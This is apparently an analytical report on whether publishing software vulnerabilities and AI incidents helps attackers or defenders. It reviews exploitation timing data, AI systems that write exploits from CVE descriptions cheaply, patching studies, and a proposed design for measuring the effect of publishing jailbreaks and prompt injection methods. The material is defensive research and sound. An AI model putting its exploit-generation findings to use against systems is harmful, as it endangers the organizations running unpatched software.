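Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". An average time between patch and exploitation doesn't establish that, because a few very early attacks can outweigh many late ones. If attackers exploited nine flaws 20 days after their patches and a tenth 250 days before its patch, the average would be −7 days, even though nine of the ten attacks came after a patch.

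The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited and measures the timing of exploitation from the day the CVE is published. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 vulnerabilities added to the list in the first half of 2026.

| From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.43% |
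| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.52% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.31% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.47% |
| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.11% |

The share in the first row fell to 28.93 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the median wait between CVE publication and known exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days. Both can happen at once because the share covers only the earliest attacks, while the median depends on the whole list. The median would fall if fewer years-old flaws joined the list, even if attackers were no quicker to exploit new ones.

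Neither number has to match Mandiant's. VulnCheck's first row counts a flaw exploited a year before publication the same as one exploited a few hours after, but the earlier exploitation would lower an average much more. The samples also differ. Mandiant (2026) bases the metrics in its annual report on its own investigations of targeted attacks, whose victims are probably more likely than most to face an attacker with a zero-day. VulnCheck takes evidence from many sources, and a third of the flaws it recently added were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites.

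Results also depend on which date a study treats as publication. Tenable, another security company, found that the first disclosure of a flaw came an average of 15.2 days before its entry in the National Vulnerability Database, which many companies rely on for warnings. A study that counted from the database entry would record some attackers as acting before publication when they had read the original announcement.

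VulnCheck records when evidence of exploitation appeared, which can be long after the attack. Some flaws in the lower rows of the table may therefore have been undetected zero-days. The first row may include some flaws that were not zero-days, because it counts attacks on the day of publication, and a fast attacker could have used the notice.

These measurements also leave out the flaws that attackers ignore. VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list for every 100 new CVEs in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. CVE publications grew by 45 percent from the previous six months, while exploited flaws grew by 10 percent. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, close to VulnCheck's figures for 2024 and 2025. Evidence on the newest flaws is still coming in, but so far a large increase in published vulnerabilities has not led to a similar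 increase in early attacks.

The date of the first attack also doesn't show how many other attackers join in later. Help Net Security reports that the three flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days. At least two groups exploited one of them, in Microsoft's SharePoint server, before the patches came out in late July, and three more did so afterwards. Some attackers were exploiting a flaw in SAP's NetWeaver before its patch came out, and several suspected Chinese espionage groups began exploiting it afterwards. A negative time-to-exploit is good evidence that the first attacker didn't need the publication, but these later groups may have learned of the flaws from it.

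### Surges before disclosure

Some attackers also seem to start preparing before a flaw becomes public. GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors unsolicited internet traffic, spent 103 days tracking scanning and attacks against routers, firewalls and similar devices from 18 vendors. It identified 104 surges in activity, 68 of which came before the targeted vendor disclosed a vulnerability. The median lead was 11 days, though CyberScoop's *Network ‘background noise’ may predict the next big edge-device vulnerability* reports nine. Eight surges against Cisco products came before the company disclosed one maximum-severity flaw, the earliest by 39 days.

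GreyNoise's data are weaker than the claim its founder, Andrew Morris, made to CyberScoop that large surges happen "virtually every time" because somebody knows about a vulnerability. GreyNoise matched surges to vendors, not to individual flaws, and large vendors disclose vulnerabilities so often that many surges would precede one by coincidence. SC Media's *GreyNoise finds attacker activity surges before vulnerability disclosures* (2026) reports that about half of the surges came within three weeks of a disclosure, 36 percent more than expected by chance. If that is a relative increase, about 37 percent would have matched anyway. The 68 matched surges also involved only 33 vulnerabilities, so many of them were repeated warnings of the same disclosure.

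Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that disclosures followed 42 percent of the surges in attempts to run code on the devices, compared with 57 percent of the scanning surges. Attempts to run code were the worst predictor of a disclosure, but they should have been the best if the surges came from people who already had an exploit. There were only 12 such surges, too few to conclude much. An earlier GreyNoise report suggested that some surges come from attackers listing devices for later use, while others come from probing that leads to the discovery of a new flaw. In both cases, the surge can begin before anyone knows about the flaw.

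GreyNoise sells this kind of intelligence, so it benefits if customers trust the warning. But it advised readers to treat the findings as hypotheses to investigate, not as a validated detection method. The study makes it more plausible that attackers sometimes know about a flaw a week or two before the public does, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Exploits written with AI

In the older studies, turning a patch or a public description into an exploit took a skilled attacker and time. AI systems can now do part of that work. Researchers mostly report how often the systems succeed and what they cost, not how many days they save.

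*FORGE* (2026) summarizes several tests of how well AI systems can exploit or reproduce published vulnerabilities. In an early test, agents built on GPT-4 exploited 87 percent of 15 vulnerabilities when given their descriptions. GPT-3.5, several open-source models and vulnerability scanners exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). A later system, CVE-GENIE, reproduced 51 percent of 841 vulnerabilities at a cost of $2.77 each. Another system, PoCGen, succeeded on 77 percent of a selected set of vulnerabilities in JavaScript packages. On CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, the best result was 13 percent.

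The range is wide because the tests use different flaws and define success differently, so their results cannot be combined into a single success rate for AI. Most of CVE-GENIE's listed failures came from time limits, cost limits or trouble setting up the vulnerable software, rather than from a demonstrated inability to write the exploit. Newer models would probably do better.

The cost of generating an exploit is low enough to change which attackers can try. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports about 248 new CVEs a day. At CVE-GENIE's price, trying to exploit all of them would cost less than $700 a day. The same paper notes that, with leading models in general, exploit generation often takes a lot of computing resources. It also notes that these models frequently refuse, though refusals are an obstacle only to people who depend on a model that somebody else controls.

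Publication may help these AI systems more than it helps an expert. *FORGE* also mentions a test in which even the best models found and patched only a fraction of 22 new, unpublished vulnerabilities. Finding and patching a flaw is a different task from exploiting one that has already been described, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a good description still saves an AI system a great deal of work.

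So far, the timing of real attacks shows little sign of this. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication has stayed about level in VulnCheck's data. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. VulnCheck also examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. It had evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, which is about the usual rate. Attackers had used only one of the 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding vulnerabilities with AI. But these data end in mid-2026, and reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than attacking a defended network.

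The usual compromise in an incident report is to describe the flaw exactly but leave out the exploit code. If an AI system can write that code for a few dollars, as the laboratory results suggest, leaving it out will delay attackers less than it used to.

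## How defenders respond to published vulnerabilities and breaches

Publication helps defenders only if they act on what they learn, and they have less time to do so when attackers move faster. For a software flaw, the vendor must write a patch, other companies must check whether their own products contain the same flaw, security firms must write rules for detecting attacks, and users must install the patch. Vendors usually move faster once a flaw is public, but users are much slower, and some never install the patch.

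### Vendors and deadlines

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that carried vulnerability reports, to measure how disclosure affects vendors' patching. Disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

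Publication also lets new attackers in, which offsets part of the 29 days that customers gain. Suppose a vendor would take 60 days to patch a secret flaw and 31 days to patch a published one. Publication spares customers 29 days of attacks by people who already knew about the flaw, but for the first 31 days anyone who reads the report can attack too. The 29-day estimate may also be too high, because people may be quicker to publish a flaw that attackers are already using, and those attacks would hurry the vendor even without publication.

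Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues think this may be because CERT/CC communicates better with vendors and gives them a useful analysis of the flaw. CERT/CC may also have taken on flaws that vendors would have patched faster anyway. If the first explanation is right, a vendor's speed depends on who tells it about the flaw as well as on whether the public knows.

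Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, relies on the threat of publication. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch and publishes the details if they miss the deadline. If a vendor releases the patch in time, Project Zero gives users 30 days to install it before explaining how the flaw works. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes this delay as a cushion for businesses.

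Most vendors meet Project Zero's deadline for fixing reported flaws. Vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021, according to *A walk through Project Zero metrics* (Schoen, 2022). They took an average of 52 days in 2021, compared with about 80 days three years earlier. But the data included no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, and many of the vendors were large companies with their own security staff. A small software project might take longer.

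A vendor's patch may also have to pass through another company before customers can install it. A phone maker, for example, might have to add a chip supplier's fix to its own software. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, calls this the upstream gap and reports that it considerably lengthens the life of a vulnerability. Since July 2025 Project Zero has therefore announced each discovery about a week after reporting it to the vendor. The notice gives the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. One entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) shows only that the team reported something in Apple's macOS Frameworks on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

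A company that builds on the affected product can then ask its supplier about the fix, though it can't yet look for the flaw itself. An attacker also learns which product to search. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Project Zero Tackles Upstream Patch Gap With New Policy*, the policy should not affect the exploitation of new flaws. The security writer Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about it in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*. The notice probably reveals little about a large product such as macOS, but it could narrow the search a lot for a library with only a few thousand lines of code. Project Zero still calls the policy a trial.

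AI may also be finding flaws faster than vendors can deal with them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published CVEs. Some of the other findings may be duplicates or mistakes, and vendors may have fixed others without requesting a CVE, so the gap doesn't show how many flaws remain unpatched. But if many of them are real and still unpatched, vendors will find a 90-day deadline harder to meet.

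### Detecting attacks and checking other systems

Security firms and outside researchers can't do much with a warning that lacks technical details. On July 30, 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections, announced that an attacker could take over a server by sending it an overlong message. Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, used the technical details to build a harmless test for whether a server had been patched. One field in the message had room for 8 bytes, but unpatched servers didn't check the length. Rescorla sent 9 bytes. A patched server rejected the message, while an unpatched one accepted it and kept working normally.

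An attacker needs to know about the same field that Rescorla's test used, but sends more data. Intrusion detection systems, which search network traffic for signs of attack, flagged Rescorla's probes as attempts to exploit the flaw, so somebody had evidently written rules to detect such attempts. Rescorla could not have built the test from an announcement that only told users to update.

A vague announcement can also misdirect defenders. In 2002 even security experts disagreed about which programs the OpenSSL flaw affected. One advisory told users to reinstall several programs that used other parts of OpenSSL and were never at risk. Rescorla thinks some administrators put off the update because it looked like a much bigger job than it was.

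The opposite mistake is to fix one program and overlook another that contains the same code, which could easily happen with WinRAR's unpacking code. *The Attack of the Clones*, a study of patching on 8.4 million Windows computers, found that shared code and multiple installations of a program create this kind of threat. A user might update one media player and still have the flaw in another. An AI developer faces a similar problem if it fixes its chatbot but overlooks an older product that uses the same model.

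### Users who do not install the patch

Rescorla also measured how fast administrators patched. The sample was 891 web servers running OpenSSL, which Rescorla found through a search engine and then tested twice a day. After a week, administrators had fixed only 23 percent of them. After two weeks they had fixed less than a third, although the flaw allowed complete control of the server and most major suppliers of the software had an update ready within two days. The following curve fits the first four weeks well:

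V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60

V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable t days after the announcement. The first term halves about every six days, so most of the administrators who responded to the warning did so quickly. The 60 is constant, so the curve implies that the warning alone would never have persuaded the administrators of the other 60 percent of servers to patch.

On September 13 a worm called Slapper began infecting servers through the flaw, and a second wave of patching followed that was on course to leave about a third of the servers vulnerable. Rescorla concludes that about a third of administrators patch when they hear of a flaw, a third wait until there is an exploit, and a third do nothing. Waiting can be sensible, because a hurried patch can introduce new faults. OpenSSL's first fix made it easy to crash a server, and few of those who had installed it went on to install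 the corrected version.

The second wave gives some support to full disclosure, since it suggests that a visible exploit persuades people who ignore a warning. But these administrators were reacting to a worm that was already breaking into servers. A published proof of concept might have persuaded fewer of them, and attackers could have used it against the servers that were still unprotected. Rescorla takes no side on full disclosure in general, but argues that a vendor planning to publish full details after a patch should do so within a month or not at all, because almost everyone who will respond to the warning has done so by then. Project Zero's 30-day wait is close to that limit.

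Administrators could also have closed the hole more easily by changing one setting to switch off an outdated version of the encryption protocol, which hardly any visitors still needed. Only five servers in the sample consistently appeared to have it switched off. The original announcement mentioned that the flaw affected only systems with the old version enabled, but more than 90 percent of the vendors' advisories left this out. Including it would have helped users considerably and given attackers very little new information, since they could read the original announcement.

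That study covers one flaw and is more than twenty years old, but current figures are not reassuring. The latest edition of the telecommunications company Verizon's annual data breach study looks at flaws in a CISA catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), 13,000 organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to patch one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 31 percent of breaches began with software vulnerabilities, more than began with stolen passwords.

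Verizon's explanation, quoted by CyberScoop, is that there are often "too many vulnerabilities and not enough time". Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organizations had nearly 50 percent more catalogued flaws to patch in 2025. Verizon's data predate the recent surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws, so that surge didn't cause the increase. The load has grown since then. Microsoft's July 2026 update fixed a record 622 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop (2026), and the previous record was 206 in June. One update can fix many flaws, so users don't have three times as much work, but a company still has to check that the update won't break anything.

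Qualys, a security company that gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, presents the decline differently in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which counts each instance of a flaw rather than each organization. Four weeks after a flaw entered the CISA catalog, 35 percent of instances were still open in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2024. Yet the median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days, and companies closed more instances than ever. The number of instances grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over four years.

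The 9 days and Verizon's 43 days probably differ because they count different things. A company with a thousand affected computers might fix most within a week but need another month for the last few, and it hasn't fully patched the flaw until it has fixed them all. An attacker may need only one of those last few to get in. Abbasi argues that no amount of extra staff can keep up and that companies need automatic repair, which Qualys sells. Some of the growth may come from Qualys monitoring more computers, in which case it overstates how much harder the job has become for any one company.

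In both the Qualys and Rescorla studies, many systems remained vulnerable a month after a serious public warning. The difference between Qualys's 35 percent and Rescorla's 60 percent does not show that users have become almost twice as good at patching. Qualys's customers pay someone to look for their unpatched flaws, and Qualys starts counting when CISA lists a flaw as exploited, which may be long after its publication.

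### When the news is a breach

Reports of breaches can help even people who have nothing to patch. In the 2000s, most American states adopted laws requiring companies to notify people whose personal data is lost or stolen. Customers can then protect themselves, for example by watching their bank accounts or blocking new credit in their names. Companies also have more reason to spend money on preventing breaches if they expect to have to disclose them.

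*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimates that disclosure laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 percent. States adopted the laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states with and without a law. They used consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009.

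This benefit is modest, and complaints are an imperfect measure of it. People who receive a breach notice may be more likely to notice a theft and complain about it, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. A company may also notify customers nationwide because one state requires it, so people in states without a law benefit too and the difference between states shrinks. But a state that passes such a law may take other measures against identity theft around the same time, and the estimate could include the effects of those measures. The estimate also doesn't separate what customers did to protect themselves from what companies spent on security.

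After an AI incident, notifying customers helps them protect themselves only if they can make the stolen material less useful. If an intruder copies conversations and access keys from an AI developer, a prompt notice lets customers cancel the keys and change any passwords they had typed into the chatbot. The developer has to know whose data the intruder took and tell those people before the thief uses it. If the intruder copies model weights, customers have nothing to cancel. The people in most danger may be those the thief later attacks with the model, and neither they nor the developer can know who they are.

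A developer might invest more in security if disclosing a breach would lose it business customers or bring scrutiny from a regulator. Developers rarely report incidents unprompted, so getting them to disclose breaches probably requires a legal duty to report, which helps only if they expect to be caught when they break it.

In a breach notice, a developer can tell customers what they need to know, which is what the intruder took and what they should do about it, without explaining how the intruder got in. A regulator can ask for the technical details privately. The notice gives other attackers almost nothing to use, although the thief will learn from it that the developer has discovered the theft.

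### One model on a server, or many copies

In Rescorla's sample, servers were much more likely to have the OpenSSL patch if one company ran many of them.

| Servers in the sample at the same provider | Number of servers | Still vulnerable after 27 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 673 | 71% |
| 5 to 15 | 46 | 50% |
| 15 to 30 | 69 | 33% |
| 30 to 100 (one company, Verio) | 69 | 15% |

Rescorla had to guess from internet addresses which servers belonged together, so the groups are approximate. Large providers presumably had staff who followed security news, and one decision by a provider could protect dozens of customers who had never heard of the flaw, or leave them all exposed. A provider called Alabanza had patched none of its servers after 27 days, then patched all of them when the worm appeared.

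An AI model that runs only on its developer's machines is an extreme case of this. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs or switch off a feature, and the change reaches every user at once. If the fix works, the patched share θ in the attack equation can go from 0 to 1 in an afternoon. A bad change reaches everyone just as quickly, so the developer still needs time for testing. Companies that build products on the model may also have work to do, for example if the flaw lets a stranger give their AI assistant instructions by email.

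When a developer fixes a model centrally, users don't have to install anything. That leaves little reason to wait another 30 days after the fix before publishing, and less reason to publish for the users' sake. The remaining security benefit of publishing goes mainly to other developers, whose models may have the same flaw, and to customers who need to find out whether someone attacked them before the fix.

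Downloaded weights are closer to ordinary software, because the developer can release a corrected model but can't alter the copies people already have. If the danger is an attack on honest users, such as prompt injection against a company's AI assistant, the new version helps everyone who installs it, though Rescorla's results suggest that many will be slow to do so. Weights are worse than ordinary software if the danger is that criminals will use the model themselves. Updates by honest users then make little difference, because the criminals can keep the old version.

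## Measuring the net effect

Publishing a flaw brings in attackers sooner but also makes vendors patch sooner, and most researchers have measured these effects one at a time. To find out which matters more, a researcher would need to know how much harm the same flaw does with and without publication, but nobody can observe both. Researchers usually compare groups of flaws disclosed in different ways instead, and adjust for other differences between the groups.

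### Full and limited disclosure at 960 firms

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared full disclosure of software flaws with limited disclosure, in which the finder first told the vendor or a security company. They matched 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, recorded in 2006 and 2007, to entries in the National Vulnerability Database. These systems protected working companies, unlike the honeypots used in earlier research. Both groups of flaws eventually became public, so the study can't show what would have happened if they had never been published.

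Mitra and Ransbotham used three statistical models. They used a non-linear regression to describe how attacks spread from firm to firm over time, which let them separate how soon attacks spread from how many firms they eventually reached. They used a Cox model to estimate the risk that a firm not yet attacked through a given flaw would be attacked through it on a given day. The third was a Poisson model, a standard method for analyzing counts.

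Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and each firm's daily risk of a first attack was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same, and the main difference was that they started and ended sooner. An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found a slight increase in the number of firms attacked and slightly fewer attacks overall.

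In an article for LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham decline to treat these results as an argument for limited disclosure. Attackers abandon a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end to the attacks suggests that defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier. According to notes on the blog rud.is from a 2011 talk on the research, vendors were also faster to patch flaws that were disclosed immediately, but the speaker wouldn't endorse immediate disclosure for all flaws either.

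The explanation is plausible, but alerts alone can't confirm it. Attackers may also stop because they have tried every firm they wanted to, or because they have found a more useful flaw. Defenders don't always respond faster after details are published. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that releasing exploit code before a patch brought attacks forward by an average of 98 days without leading to earlier repairs or detection rules.

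The same number of attacks can also do different amounts of harm, depending on how many systems are patched when they occur. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts under either policy, but make them earlier under full disclosure. If 90 percent of systems are unpatched at that point, 900 attempts succeed, compared with 500 if the attacks come later, when 50 percent are unpatched. But if full disclosure also led defenders to patch faster, so that only 40 percent of systems were unpatched when the early attacks came, 400 would succeed and full disclosure would be the safer policy. The number of alerts would be the same in all three cases, because an alert records an attempt whether or not it succeeds.

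Full disclosure made a bigger difference when people were reporting many vulnerabilities. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose such periods because security staff are spread thin. If so, publication could be more harmful now that the number of CVEs is growing quickly, although data from 2006 and 2007 can't establish that.

### Flaws bought from their finders

Some companies buy vulnerabilities from researchers to get the flaws fixed. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) studied two of these buyers, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, which told vendors about the flaws privately and gave their own subscribers early protection. Of the 13,249 flaws published in 2006 and 2007, 345 came through one of the two. The study had full alert data for 1,252 flaws, and attackers had exploited only 153 of those.

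The table converts their estimates, which adjust for differences such as how complex each flaw was to exploit, into percentages.

| Outcome | Flaws sold through a market, compared with others | Significant at the usual 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of exploitation at any time in the study | 27% lower | No |
| Risk within a month of disclosure | 55% lower | No |
| Risk within a week of disclosure | 73% lower | No |
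| Number of alerts per flaw | 28% lower | Yes |

Only 39 flaws came under attack within a week, so the large reduction in the third row is very uncertain and could be zero. The evidence for a reduction in the number of alerts is better, with a plausible range of about 8 to 44 percent. In the 2012 journal version, Ransbotham and colleagues report that markets reduced both the risk of exploitation and the number of attempts. The market studies and the comparison of full with limited disclosure appear to use the same alerts, so they can't independently confirm each other.

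Flaws that had a patch when they became public faced about half the risk of exploitation, which supports telling the vendor first. Another result is harder to interpret. Exploitation was 2.4 times as likely if a signature for detecting attacks already existed on the day of disclosure, and 5.7 times as likely in the first week. Ransbotham and colleagues take this as some evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works. That was one of the main worries about markets, because a buyer that sends protection to its subscribers may also give clues to anyone who can reverse-engineer it.

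### Errors in the comparison

The signature result has a simpler explanation. This kind of intrusion detection system raises an alert only when traffic matches a signature, so attacks on a flaw produce no alerts until someone writes a signature for it. A signature available on the first day therefore makes attacks visible from that day. Security companies may also write signatures first for the flaws they most expect attackers to use.

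In most research on disclosure, recorded attacks can rise after publication even if actual attacks do not, because defenders then know what to look for. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities have the same weakness because they include only those that somebody noticed being exploited. Bilge and Dumitras only partly avoided this problem by searching old download records.

Finders may also handle dangerous flaws differently from minor ones. In the market data, flaws that exposed confidential information or could interrupt a service were more likely to have gone through a market, while flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network were less likely to. Researchers can adjust for features recorded in a database, but it is much harder to adjust for whether criminals were already discussing a flaw. Ransbotham and colleagues write that security professionals discover many of the flaws outside the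 markets only after attackers have begun to exploit them. Those flaws would have drawn more attacks however people disclosed them, so the comparison probably makes markets look better than they are.

Attackers who abandon one flaw may move on to another. A study that counts attacks on each flaw separately would show the end of the first attacks as a benefit of publication but miss the attacks that replaced them. It could also miss a benefit if the published report led other vendors to fix similar flaws that attackers would otherwise have found.

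A count of alerts, like the attack equation, gives a harmless scan the same weight as a disastrous intrusion. Averages can also hide differences in who is harmed. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer or less sophisticated people may suffer more of the harm from disclosure. Their sample was firms that paid a security company, so it contains little information about how such people fared.

Some of the benefits claimed for disclosure would take years to appear. A vendor embarrassed by a published flaw may hire better programmers, and other vendors may do the same to avoid similar embarrassment. Some evidence suggests that publicity changes how companies behave. *Reputation as Public Policy for Internet Security* (Tang, Linden and colleagues, 2012) describes a field study in eight countries that published information about outgoing spam on a website, SpamRankings.net, and estimates that disclosure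 reduced the spam by about 16 percent. Spam is unusually easy to count, but nobody can count the vulnerabilities that a more careful programmer never wrote. Two years of alerts would also be too short a period to show the improvement.

A randomized experiment would remove some of these problems, but somebody would have to choose at random which dangerous flaws to publish. Researchers also need records that usually belong to security companies. Ransbotham and colleagues obtained theirs from SecureWorks, where one of the three worked. Even with billions of alerts, few flaws came under attack, and fewer still soon after disclosure. These are probably the main reasons so few people have tried to measure the net effect.

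### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a flaw secret is less useful if somebody else is about to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often different people find the same flaw, and people often cite one study against the other.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart at the research institute RAND, studied exploits from a private group that sold or used them. The collection contained 207 exploits developed between 2002 and 2016, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), instead used more than 2,600 flaws reported to software developers and looked for cases in which two different parties had reported the same flaw.

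| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the flaws came from | A private stock of exploits | Reports on Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL |
| What counts as a second discovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and discloses it | A different party reports the same flaw |
| Result | 5.7% a year | 12.7% over the whole period of the data |

The percentages measure different things. At 5.7 percent a year, about 16 percent of secret flaws would come out within three years, which is more than 12.7 percent. But flaws in the second study were rediscovered much sooner. For Chrome, the overall rate was 10.8 percent, and more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. More than 6 percent of Chrome's flaws were therefore rediscovered within a month, compared with 5.7 percent of the secret flaws in a year.

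The choice of flaws probably explains much of the remaining difference. A group that makes its living from secret exploits has good reason to keep flaws that other people are unlikely to find. Researchers looking for flaws in Chrome often search the same code, perhaps with similar tools, and Google's rewards attract more of them. The rate also varied between products, from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android.

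Both methods miss discoveries that attackers keep to themselves. CyberScoop describes the RAND rate as the chance that someone else will find and disclose a hoarded flaw, and Herr and colleagues examined reports of flaws. Their data also can't show how long rediscovery would have continued if a flaw had stayed open, because people have little reason to report a flaw once the developer has fixed it. This may partly explain why so many of the repeat reports came in the first month.

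The figures from Herr and colleagues correct an earlier version, published in July 2017. That version relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates, but many of these duplicates came from Google's automated testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The researchers checked the records by hand and published lower rates for Chrome and Firefox that October. In the July summary, they also claimed that rediscovery of flaws kept secret by the US government might be the source of up to one-third of zero-days detected each year. The revised paper drops the thought experiment about intelligence agencies, so this claim is not one of its findings.

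A developer can use these rates to estimate the risk of a short delay. At the RAND rate, the chance that somebody else finds and discloses a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 percent. If the flaw resembles those in Chrome, the chance of a second discovery is above 6 percent in the first month alone, though most people who report flaws to Google are presumably not attackers. Both rates are too low to support the claim that attackers always know about a flaw already. A delay of several years is harder to justify, especially if the flaw is in widely used software that many people are searching for flaws.

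Fixing a flaw is worth less if attackers can easily find another. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always contains more undiscovered vulnerabilities. It quotes the security writer Dan Geer, who thinks flaws are scarce enough for somebody to buy up the whole market, and Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful but unevenly distributed. Rediscovery rates fit Schneier's description fairly well, because two people would seldom find the same flaw if flaws were plentiful and all equally hard to find.

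### What a study of AI incidents would need

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether publishing details of AI incidents did more harm than good. Researchers could adapt the methods used for software to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people attempt often enough to count. Thefts of model weights are too rare for this approach.

| Record needed | What it would be used for | Who has it |
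|---|---|---|
| The date of each disclosure and how much detail it gave | Comparing general warnings with working examples | Mostly public, in developers' reports and incident databases |
| Attempts to use the same method, before and after | Measuring the change in attacks | Each developer, in its own logs |
| Similar weaknesses that nobody has published yet | Estimating what would have happened anyway | Developers and programs that pay for reports of flaws |
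| Dates of new filters, model updates and account bans | Separating better defenses from fewer attacks | Each developer |

The logs must come from several developers. A developer will often fix its own model before publishing, so its logs might show very little harm while attackers are using the published method on a competitor's model. The other developers' logs would also show whether those companies had used the report to protect themselves.

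To avoid the problem with signatures, each developer should write one detector and run it on stored conversations from before and after publication. The detector would have to recognize the method, not only the published wording, because people will rewrite a jailbreak. A detector that broad will flag some innocent conversations, so reviewers who don't know the publication date should check a sample. They should also try to identify researchers and curious customers, many of whom will test a jailbreak as soon as they read about it.

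The basic calculation subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the published group:

effect = (published after − published before) − (unpublished after − unpublished before)

A study that records only attempted attacks could wrongly conclude that publishing a jailbreak helps attackers more than defenders. As an invented example, suppose attempts to use a published jailbreak rise from 40 to 400 a day, while attempts to use a similar unpublished one rise from 40 to 60. Publication appears to have added 340 attempts a day. Suppose also that half of all attempts worked at first, and that developers who read the report then cut the published jailbreak's success rate to 5 percent. It still succeeds 20 times a day, while successes with the unpublished one rise from 20 to 30. By this comparison, publication prevented 10 successful attacks a day.

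The two jailbreaks would have to be similar in severity and ease of use, and reading about one must not teach people how to use the other. Developers could make the comparison fairer by choosing some publication dates at random. For example, they could draw lots to decide whether to publish the details of a low-risk flaw they have already fixed after 30 days or 90. They would publish only details they had already planned to release.

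Developers could also measure rediscovery much as Herr and colleagues did, by counting how often different people privately report the same jailbreak. The rate might be much higher than for software, since searching for jailbreaks takes little technical skill. A low rate would give developers a stronger case for keeping quiet while they work on a fix.

AI developers hold most of this evidence privately. Conversations contain personal information, companies delete them after a time, and a developer may not want outsiders to know how often its defenses fail. Each developer could run the search itself and give an independent researcher only daily totals and the dates of its defensive changes. The totals would still leave out the use of models that people download and run on their own computers, since no developer has logs of that use.

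## Which attackers learn from publication

Counts of attacks before and after publication don't show which attackers learned from it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect attackers whose ability falls between incapable and expert to gain the most, and they call this range the "Goldilocks zone".

A simple formula gives the same result. Let p be an attacker's counterfactual possession of the knowledge, and a the probability of being able to apply it. Publication then raises the chance that this attacker can attack by

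a(1 − p)

In an invented example, an intelligence agency with a = 0.95 and p = 0.9 gains about 10 percentage points, a criminal gang with a = 0.6 and p = 0.2 gains 48, and a novice with a = 0.02 and p = 0.01 gains only 2.

The range of attackers who gain from publication can widen at either end. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could make a discovery, almost every attacker has almost no chance of making it independently, so even very capable ones gain a lot from reading about it. If the publication includes exploit code that anyone can run, even people with hardly any skill can almost certainly use it.

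Different parts of one publication can also help different groups. Shevlane and Dafoe expect code to be most useful to less capable attackers, since experts could rebuild it from the written explanation. A strong insight is most useful to capable groups that couldn't quite have reached it themselves, and model weights are most useful to people who couldn't afford to train the model.

### What each kind of attacker gains

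The table applies this reasoning to incident reports. It describes typical cases, and some criminal gangs are better at this work than some governments.

| Attacker | Usually has already | What a report can add |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | Skilled staff, money, sometimes secret exploits | News that defenders have noticed its operation; another group's methods to imitate |
| Organized crime | Tools, servers, contacts who sell exploits | A proven method to build into existing tools |
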